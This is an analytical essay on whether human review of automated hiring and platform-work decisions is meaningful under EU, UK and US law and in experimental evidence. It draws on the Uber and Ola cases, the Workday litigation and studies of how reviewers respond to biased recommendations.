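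The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that a court could judge its role only job by job, because each customer switches on and configures the disputed features and each customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

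Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence on whether the software discriminates, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply. It does show that applicants can learn little from a rejection about what caused it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

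If she accepts that the answer depends on each recruiter's conduct, few applicants will be able to afford to find out. A claimant acting alone would have to obtain an employer's settings and records to learn whether software had ranked him for one job.

### Involvement or purpose

A rule based on human involvement has an advantage because applicants care most about whether someone considered their case, and an employer that pays people to do this properly has reduced one of the risks the law addresses. Under the AI Act, this does not count in the employer's favor when the system is classified, so a small firm might reasonably ask why it should hide the scores until the recruiter has written her own shortlist.

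A test of human involvement is difficult to apply because it depends on facts that are inside the employer's offices and can change from week to week. The employer knows these facts, judges them first and saves money if the answer is that people decide. Nominal review costs little and looks the same from outside as real review. Even sincere review may not help much if reviewers tend to follow a biased score, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

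A system's intended purpose is easier to check than how much the human decides. An authority can read the manual and sales material, and the purpose is usually the same for every customer. Providers also assess their own systems, but a provider that relies on the AI Act's filter must register the system, while an employer that decides it is outside the scope of Local Law 144 need not tell anyone.

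The New York evidence shows that outsiders cannot measure compliance with the law, but not how many employers evaded it. It therefore supports a narrower criticism of involvement tests than people sometimes make. There is no European record to compare it with, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for employment don't apply yet.

Some of New York's trouble also comes from how the city designed the law rather than from the involvement test. The city could require every employer that scores or ranks applicants with software to publish either an audit or a short statement of why the law doesn't apply. An employer could still give a false reason, but the department, a journalist or a rejected applicant could then check it.

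The purpose of the software seems the better test of whether a law should apply, and the quality of human review can then determine which duties the employer still has. California's dismissal law comes close to this, although it lets employers judge for themselves when they rely "primarily" on a system. A company that has to prove its managers checked a score will need records of what they looked at and what they changed.

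## Uber and Ola drivers: what makes a human review real

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether people at the ride-hailing company Uber had properly checked what its fraud software found. Uber described a procedure with staff, rules and a check by a second person, but the judges were not persuaded that this amounted to a real review. The court gave two other judgments the same day concerning Uber and its competitor Ola.

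Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, brought the cases for members of a British drivers' union and a driver based in Portugal, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. On appeal, the drivers wanted to know how the companies' software had made decisions about them. As in SCHUFA, their right to an explanation depended on whether those decisions were solely automated.

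### From a fraud alert to a closed account

Uber had told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because they had committed fraud, which broke its terms. They could no longer work through the app and lost a significant part of their income. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, notes that there was no personal contact.

*Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's claim that software only started the process by flagging possible fraud, and that two members of a specialist risk team then examined the case, following internal protocols. The team worked in Krakow, while the drivers were in Britain and Portugal. The drivers said that nobody had heard their side.

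On paper this is a more careful arrangement than many employers have. The haulage company's recruiter works alone, and no one checks her rejections.

In 2021 the lower court had ordered Uber to share some of the data behind two suspensions, but it did not accept that the suspensions had happened without human input, Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands* reported. The same court did treat Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, according to the union ADCU's account of the case, *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*.

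The Court of Appeal reversed the finding on Uber's reviews. It held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the Krakow staff had. The drivers had had no chance to speak to the staff, who therefore had only Uber's account.

### Who has to prove that the review was real

The two courts seem to have disagreed mainly about proof. After the 2021 rulings, the drivers' organisations complained that the court had put too much of the burden of proof on workers. The complaint was fair, because a driver in London cannot find out who looked at his file in Krakow, what training they had or how long they spent on it, while Uber could have produced all of that information.

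Zwenne (2023), in *collectieve acties over de Avg & UAvg*, slides for a course on Dutch data protection law, asks whether the appeal judgment partly reversed the burden of proof. The judgment can also be read more modestly, since companies already have to be able to show that they comply with the GDPR, and Uber was the party relying on the review. On this reading, it is reasonable to ask a company that says people made the decision to identify them.

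The court held that Uber had failed to show that the reviews were much more than a symbolic act. Some summaries report a broader finding. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by the EU's agency for research on working conditions, states that the court found the reviews were only a symbolic act. Perhaps the Krakow team was excellent and Uber documented its work badly. The court also didn't hold that two reviewers are too few, or that every review requires an interview.

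Better evidence would have included the reviewers' job descriptions and training, their notes on these drivers, and how often they had cleared someone the software had flagged, all recorded before the dispute began.

### What the drivers could then demand

The drivers had asked how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court largely granted the requests but refused one driver's, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), an academic commentary on all three judgments. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court answered that they could protect their secrets by giving partial information, but had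 no grounds to withhold everything.

Metikoš disagrees, however, with the court's reading of the GDPR's right to an explanation as covering only solely automated decisions. The court relied on the English and French versions because the Dutch text could be read more broadly. He replies that the English and French can also be read broadly, and points out that in 2020 Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. He also argues that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and that the worker then has just as much reason to want an explanation.

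The court's reading is defensible, since people can give their own reasons for a dismissal. But it also rewards employers for claiming that their staff decided, so the court's insistence on proof matters more.

The drivers had won the right to an explanation, but in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not properly explained the dismissal of two of them. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

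### The fine of August 2026

Three years later, in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber a far larger sum, €824,990,000, for how it deactivated drivers. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's announcement, says the fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), from the trade publication PPC Land, reports that the decisions date from 2018 to 2022 and that the authority says Uber has since stopped the practice.

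Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021 (Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure covers only one year and one reason, so it is weak evidence of how many drivers Uber suspended temporarily.

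The fine and the 2023 judgment concern different failures. According to the regulator, nobody looked at the drivers' cases at all. If that is correct, the legal analysis is fairly easy. In the 2023 Krakow case, people did look, and the court had to decide whether that was enough. Most employers that use scoring tools have someone who looks at the cases, so the Krakow judgment is the more useful guide for them, although it is older and involved much less money.

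### What the law asks of a reviewer

A reviewer can fail to correct a wrong result because she doesn't notice the error, isn't allowed to change the result, or lacks the time and information to examine it. An employer has to fix each problem differently, and the rules cover some of these problems more fully than others.

The AI Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

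- to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies (point a);
- to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (point b);
- to interpret the output correctly (point c);
- to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output (point d).

Article 26(2) then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Oversight also needs software that lets those people intervene. The employer is at fault if the software has an override button but head office forbids managers to press it. If managers have full permission to override but the software sends the dismissal notice before they can open the file, the vendor has probably failed too.

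Data protection authorities have written about this subject for longer, because they need to know when a decision stops being solely automated. The 2018 European guidelines on automated decisions rule out a "token gesture" and require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turns these brief requirements into practical questions. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025.

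The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the test into statute. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, asks whether a person has real influence over the decision before it is applied and the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it.

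| | Noticing an error | Changing the result | Time and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | Understanding of the system, correct interpretation, competence and training | Power to disregard, override or reverse; authority | "Necessary support", with no mention of time |
| European guidelines | Competence | Authority to change the decision | All relevant data |
| Dutch guidance | Knowledge of AI, training, an interface that doesn't encourage over-reliance | Genuine authority to override | Manageable workload, suitable timing, factors beyond the software's inputs |
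| UK guidance | Competence | Authority and discretion, before the decision applies | Real consideration of every candidate |

None of these texts sets a minimum review time or a required qualification. The Dutch draft is explicitly not a checklist. The AI Act and the UK statute are binding law, and the rest is guidance.

### Competence to notice an error

Suppose the haulage company's software reports a driver for fraud because he has taken long detours and claimed the extra mileage. A manager trained in the software may know that it confuses diversions with detours, and a dispatcher with no AI training may know that the bridge on that route has been closed since March. Either could save the driver's job, but the Act's reference to competence will probably make employers think of AI training first.

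Most of the Dutch draft's examples involve ordinary knowledge of life and work. Software may flag an exceptionally high amount as possible fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. It may treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address. It may mark a warehouse worker as underperforming because she clocked in late on a day when she was at the dentist. A reviewer who can see these facts needs no technical training to understand them.

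Competence also includes being able to stand by a judgement that is hard to put into numbers. In another of the draft's examples, an assessor interviews a job applicant and thinks he lacks leadership qualities, but software has given him a 9 for leadership based on his cover letter. The assessor begins to doubt herself because the score is more precise than her impression. A manager needs to know what the 9 measures, because if it measures writing style, the interview is better evidence of leadership.

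People do not necessarily judge better than software. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that human assessors have biases and may struggle to weigh many factors at once, and that removing human bias can be a reason to use an algorithm. A human reviewer can catch some mistakes that the software cannot, and the case for having one depends on which mistakes those are.

### Authority to change the result

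Uber's reviewers followed protocols, which can either guide a decision or replace it. Staff who must check the route, the passenger's complaint and the driver's history still have to decide what the evidence shows. But if the protocol requires them to deactivate anyone with three suspicious trips, they only apply a rule, and having a second employee apply the same rule adds little. This is presumably why the UK regulator lists discretion separately from authority.

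Companies have good reasons to use strict protocols, which make treatment more consistent and leave less room for favouritism. A workable compromise is to let staff depart from the protocol as long as they write down why. The company then keeps the consistency and learns where the protocol goes wrong.

Pressure can stop a reviewer from using the authority she has in writing. The Dutch draft describes an intermediary that assesses insurance claims and tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Each assessor may still approve any claim, but she knows that someone is counting her approvals. A depot manager whose bonus depends on low fraud losses faces similar pressure when she reviews an alert.

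The UK regulator also looks for human influence on a decision before it takes effect. It says that designing or configuring a scoring model is not enough, since that happens long before anyone applies.

Fraud is a difficult case for that requirement. A platform can plausibly say that it must block a suspicious account at once, because a dishonest driver could keep inflating fares until someone reviews the account. But if the review happens the next day, the first suspension is still an automated decision. It falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if its effect is significant, and a week without income is more likely to meet that test than an hour offline. The Dutch authority included Uber's temporary suspensions in its fine, so a company that argues its suspensions were too short to be significant should be able to show how long they lasted.

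### Time and evidence

The AI Act's list for deployers includes "support", which could cover enough time to do the job, but the list doesn't mention time. This seems to me the weakest part of the rules. If the haulage company's software produces 120 alerts a day and one manager has eight hours to review them, she has four minutes for each if she takes no breaks. That is enough time to read the alert, but not to telephone the driver and find out about the bridge.

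The final Dutch guidance is more specific, calling for manageable workloads and for monitoring that includes *override rates*, the share of outputs that reviewers change, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Override rates are useful but easy to misread. As with the manager who approves nearly every roster, a low rate doesn't prove that nobody is checking, and a rate of 40 per cent may reflect either conscientious reviewers or a bad product. Someone has to check a sample of cases to find out the reason for the rate.

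Time is of little use to a reviewer who has only the information the software used, because she can repeat its calculation but has no basis for disagreeing with it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that if assessors cannot consider whether other information matters, the decision may still count as solely automated. But it does not want them to collect everything. Data protection law limits what they may gather, especially about health, and a call from an investigator can distress the person concerned.

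Findings on recruitment from the ICO, the UK regulator, show how human review can fail when there is too much to read. The ICO saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Most of the employers it contacted nevertheless believed their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates green, amber or red, and a manager has been trained to review them all. She concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button.

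This matches the haulage company's recruitment almost exactly, and it supports the claim of the applicant ranked 212th that the score decided his case. The regulator does not say how many employers it examined or how often each problem occurred, so its findings cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is. The regulator also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

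An employer's obligations here differ between the UK and the EU. Under the reformed UK rules, it may either bring real human involvement into every candidate's case or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. In the EU, an employer that accepted its decisions were automated would first have to find an exception to the prohibition in Article 22. A British employer therefore has less reason to claim falsely that its managers review the files. Whether applicants are better off depends on how well the safeguards work.

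### When the worker can answer back

A driver often has information the reviewer lacks, such as why he took a detour. Hearing from him improves the evidence and is also fairer to him. The Amsterdam court treated the lack of contact with drivers as a sign that the review had little substance.

The GDPR's right to contest covers only some solely automated decisions. If two competent people decide to dismiss a driver after a proper review, the GDPR doesn't oblige them to let him challenge the result. He has to rely on employment law, which may give a self-employed driver little protection.

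A survey published by the Dutch authority in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, PPC Land reports. The authority has since drafted guidelines on explaining automated decisions. Like the CJEU's reasoning, they treat an explanation as a means of challenging the outcome, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*.

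An Italian case shows that a right to contest decisions is of little use if the company provides no way to exercise it. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery platform Glovo, €5 million. It had begun investigating after a rider died in a road accident while working and the platform sent an automated message deactivating his account. Foodinho's software scored riders, gave those with high scores priority in booking shifts, and allocated orders. The authority found that the company had no measures in place that let riders reach a person, state their view and contest such decisions. It ordered changes, including to the messages riders receive when the company blocks an account.

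### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831. It covers digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise work that customers request online. Its rules on those systems protect self-employed people as well as employees. The directive would not cover the haulage company's warehouse staff, but it might cover the company's self-employed couriers if customers order deliveries through an app and software distributes the jobs.

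Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the effects of individual decisions that automated systems take or support. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. The wording is close to Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but the requirement for "sufficient human resources" does more to address the case of the manager with 120 alerts.

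The article also protects oversight staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. The AI Act has no equivalent for overseers, although it does protect people who report breaches of the Act. The protection could matter a great deal to a reviewer who reinstates thirty drivers in a month, because mistaken reinstatements cost the platform money and even correct ones embarrass it. It will still be hard to enforce, because an employer can find another reason not to renew a contract, and a reviewer who sees what her employer expects may comply without a dispute.

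Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. Since it covers suspensions, a platform that blocks accounts automatically and reviews them later seems to be in breach. The provision sets no standard for how thorough the human must be, so a court deciding whether a reviewer's click in Krakow is enough will probably ask the same questions as the Amsterdam judges.

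Article 11 sets out the worker's own rights. He can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported, and for a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with. If the platform restricts, suspends or terminates his account, or refuses to pay him, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. He can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise and reasoned written answer. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

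Because these rights extend to decisions that software merely supported, the driver doesn't first have to prove that nobody reviewed his case, a point the Uber drivers spent years arguing. But the directive doesn't require the platform to keep his account open during the review, and he may not be able to afford two weeks without fares. It also doesn't expressly require a different person to carry out the review, and someone asked to reconsider her own decision will often uphold it. ICO's *Human review*, guidance for organisations that use AI, lists independence among the qualities a reviewer should have.

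Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds states, so a worker generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. If a country is late, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a driver whose account is closed there has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

In a 2026 collective action in the Netherlands, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and decides who is offered it (Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*). No court has yet ruled on these claims. If they succeed, hiring better reviewers won't solve the problem, because the software makes these decisions too quickly and too often for anyone to review each one. Uber would have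 to show that an exception applies and give drivers a workable way to dispute the results, or change how it sets pay.

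## Hiring experiments: whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

The rules on human review are based on the expectation that a competent person with enough time and authority will notice a bad recommendation and change it. Researchers have tested this on hiring decisions with mixed results, so an employer can't take it for granted.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error it causes. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when a recruiter misses an expired driving licence that the software didn't flag. They may also follow advice that contradicts the evidence, such as a low score for an applicant whose CV shows the right experience.

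Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses. Awareness may not be enough. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Washington and Indiana University, tested whether people pass on an AI system's racial bias. The researchers analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. That allowed about a minute for each serious candidate, which the researchers considered realistic.

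Two candidates were White men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Names and membership of student or heritage associations signalled their race. Earlier raters had judged the four work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had picked two candidates from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often White candidates were the majority of those chosen.

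The first round had no recommendations. The other three came in random order and had simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or strongly biased. The moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured when three real language models screened CVs. In the strongly biased rounds, the software recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the software favoured White candidates and the estimated probability that participants did.

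| Recommendations | Software, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | Software, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Strong bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
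| Strong bias for non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. They resisted strong bias a little, but still followed it about nine times in ten for high-status jobs. Not every difference was statistically significant. For low-status jobs, the fall from 41.4 per cent without recommendations to 22.7 per cent could be due to chance.

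The participants weren't professional recruiters, and their choices had no real consequences. The researchers kept 1,526 of the 2,300 rounds after removing those with failed attention checks or errors in the recommendations.

The equal qualifications limit what the experiment can show. Someone who must choose three of four equally good candidates loses nothing by letting the software break the tie. Moderate bias becomes visible only over many rounds, and each participant saw one such round. So the results are good evidence that people who review cases one at a time won't remove a statistical bias. They are weaker evidence about whether a recruiter would reject a plainly unsuitable person whom the software recommends, because the software in the experiment never recommended the unqualified candidate. But ties are common in hiring. When the haulage company's recruiter chooses her last few interviewees,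 she is probably comparing people with very similar records, and a small difference in score can decide whom she picks.

Some participants said the recommendations hadn't been important to them, yet their choices shifted by an average of 49.3 per cent when strong bias ran against racial stereotypes. When it agreed with the stereotypes, their choices shifted by only 4 per cent. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an employer that asks its recruiters whether they rely on the score may get a sincere but wrong answer.

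### Professionals who often ignored the software

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who make such decisions at work, half of them from human resources and half from banking. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the study.

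To create a pool of applicants, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public (by coincidence, the same number as in the American study). As a stand-in for a job, these people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As a stand-in for a loan, they played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained two versions of the software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. In hiring, it was 85 per cent accurate, compared with 91 per cent for the generic version, although the researchers had no separate data to check either figure.

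Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair version's grades and 477 saw the generic version's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. They paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The professionals followed the generic version as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. But they followed neither very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its recommendations.

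Without AI recommendations, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair version of the AI, they no longer favoured women, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic version, they discriminated against women, and Italians were also at a disadvantage.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. That fits the 55 per cent, but the generic version still changed who got chosen. Both can be true because a weak influence can change the totals if it acts in the same direction on every pair. An employer whose recruiters often disagree with a tool therefore can't conclude that the tool has little effect.

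They also write that participants followed the generic version more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. This would happen even if participants just kept favouring the same people as before, and in the researchers' own analysis, personal preferences had the same influence with the software as without it. So the experiment doesn't show that the software amplified anyone's prejudices.

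In a summary for policymakers, EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but judging the second requires a comparison with what the software would have done by itself. The generic version strongly favoured men and the professionals followed it only loosely, so they probably reduced the discrimination against women, though they did not eliminate it.

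Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for most jobs, and participants in the experiment could not consult colleagues or meet applicants. The researchers later interviewed thirteen of the professionals, who wanted clearer guidance on when to override the recommendation and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. They put their employer's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted.

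### Recruiters who improved the list

The most encouraging evidence comes from recruiters at work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software shows the recruiter 100 recommended candidates. She can look through or skip these before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs herself. The search results hide names, photographs and gender.

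The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, the same calculation as New York City's impact ratio, so 1 means parity. If the company had just contacted the software's top choices, the ratio would have averaged 0.699. It was 0.791 for the candidates recruiters contacted from the recommended list, and 0.813 for those contacted by recruiters who skipped the list. For recruiters who looked at the list and then searched for themselves, the ratio was 0.854 overall and 0.876 for the candidates they found in their own searches.

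Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together are fairer than either alone. This is less certain because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, often based on the sector and how hard the job seemed to fill. The software's top choices were already slightly more balanced for those vacancies (0.710, against 0.699 for all of them), so part of the advantage of combining people and software may come from the vacancies themselves. The advantage is also small, at 0.063 according to the text but 0.041 when calculated from the averages.

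Comparing figures within the same vacancies gives stronger evidence that recruiters corrected some of the software's imbalance, although they couldn't see anyone's gender. Where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the software's top choices and 0.791 among the people they contacted from the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned biases from the years when recruiters still saw names and photographs. If so, recruiters who now see only experience and skills have less reason to repeat those biases.

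These figures measure gender balance and don't show whether the recruiters contacted the best people or whether anyone got a job. However, candidates on more balanced lists were no less likely to respond positively.

Several things could explain why these recruiters did better than the American participants. They viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average, could look beyond the recommendations and were free to ignore the software. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variation in the ratio, so the way the work is organised may matter more than which recruiter does it.

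### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government and argues that they share two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Police officers in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In the United States, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

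The second flaw follows from the first. An oversight rule that doesn't work makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and it moves the blame from the managers who bought the system to the employee who operates it. At the haulage company, the vendor and the directors can both say that the recruiter decides, even though she has only an afternoon to review 400 files.

He particularly criticises policies that treat frequent overrides as a safeguard. He argues that if an organisation trusts a tool only when people regularly correct it, the organisation should improve the tool or stop using it.

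Green doesn't want to leave decisions to software. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. A private employer has no public to ask, but a works council could do some of the reviewing and approving.

The usual reply is that these failures come from badly designed reviews. Green mentions one exception, a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The Jobindex recruiters are another, but their results weren't available when he wrote. Much of his evidence also comes from courts and policing, where officials risk public blame for releasing someone, unlike recruiters who invite an applicant to interview.

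Oversight may also have purposes other than accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as aspects of fairness. Applicants are treated better when a recruiter listens to them explain a career gap than when they are only scored, even if the final list is no more accurate. But the recruiter needs the power to act on what she hears, and Green objects that frontline staff are often held responsible without having that power.

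### Measures that might improve a review

If design is the answer, particular measures should make a difference, and the evidence for them is thinner than their popularity suggests.

One measure is to make the reviewer reach her own judgement before she sees the output, as in the version of the ranking tool that hides its scores until the recruiter has written a shortlist. The score then can't shape her first impression, and the company has a record of what she thought without it. None of the experiments compared this order with the reverse. At Jobindex, the most balanced results came from searches that recruiters made after seeing the recommendations, but those recruiters were looking for additional people, not reassessing the same applicants. The measure also takes a lot of time, and a recruiter who first has to read all 400 files gains little from a ranking tool. Applying the measure to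 a random sample would take less time.

Employers could also require reviewers to give reasons for agreeing with the software, not just for departing from it. Many forms require reasons only for departing, which makes agreement quicker. Requiring both removes that incentive, but a tired reviewer can copy the software's explanation into the form. The professionals in the European experiment saw a grade for every characteristic and still followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations, even wrong ones. Employers would do better to ask for a fact from the file that the software didn't use, because the reviewer has to open the file to find one.

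Planting known errors means adding invented applications with obviously wrong scores and checking whether the reviewer notices. The unqualified fifth candidate in the American experiment was a similar check. Participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15 per cent, although the software never recommended him. The method can therefore reveal inattention, but we can't tell from that experiment whether people become more careful when they expect planted cases. An employer would have to tell staff about the practice and remove the invented applicants before they took a real applicant's interview slot.

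The Danish data contain a hint that lighter caseloads might help. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers consider this a plausible reason why the ratio varied from month to month, but they didn't test it. The ratio was also higher for candidates whom recruiters contacted than for those whose details they only viewed. This may be because closer attention helps, but contacting someone is also a different decision from viewing their details.

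An employer that can't reduce the caseload could direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes software that estimates how strongly bias affected each decision and puts the most suspect first. Reviewing the top 5 per cent found 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 per cent for a random selection. The haulage company would review twenty files instead of 400. But half of the harmed candidates were in the top 1 per cent, and reviewing the next 4 per cent found only another 5 per cent of them. A company that stopped after twenty files would miss the remaining 45 per cent, who were much harder to find.

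There is also some evidence that teaching people about bias helps. In the American experiment, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status tended to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype more often, by up to 13 per cent. However, no single comparison was statistically significant, and participants' test scores didn't predict their choices. Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. Recruiters can't easily see a pattern in a single case, so showing them each month how the tool has scored men and women might help more than general training.

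Better software can make reviewers less attentive. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good. If people relax when a tool is usually right, a vendor's improvements could weaken the review meant to catch the remaining errors.

The evidence suggests that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers, since recruiters can correct a biased list under some conditions. But Green seems right that those who rely on human review should have to prove that it works. An employer can't assume that its own arrangement meets those conditions just because it has copied a sensible measure from a guidance document.

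### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Employers often offer the override rate as that proof. The rate is easy to collect, but two reviewers with the same rate can have opposite effects.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations to invite or reject an applicant, 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each override 40 recommendations. Anna reads the files and corrects 30 errors, but also reverses 10 correct recommendations. Ben picks his 40 at random. Since one recommendation in ten is wrong, he can expect to correct 4 errors and reverse 36 correct recommendations.

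| | No review | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 30 | 4 |
| Correct results reversed | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Wrong results at the end | 100 | 80 | 132 |

Anna and Ben each override 4 per cent of recommendations. Anna reduces the number of wrong results by a fifth, while Ben increases it by about a third, so the company would do better without his review. In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer reduces the number of wrong results only if more than half of her overrides are right.

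A target for overrides would make matters worse. If head office required an 8 per cent override rate as evidence of real scrutiny, Ben could comply by overriding 80 cases at random, which would leave 164 wrong results. Anna would have to change 40 more cases, and she has presumably already changed the ones she was surest about.

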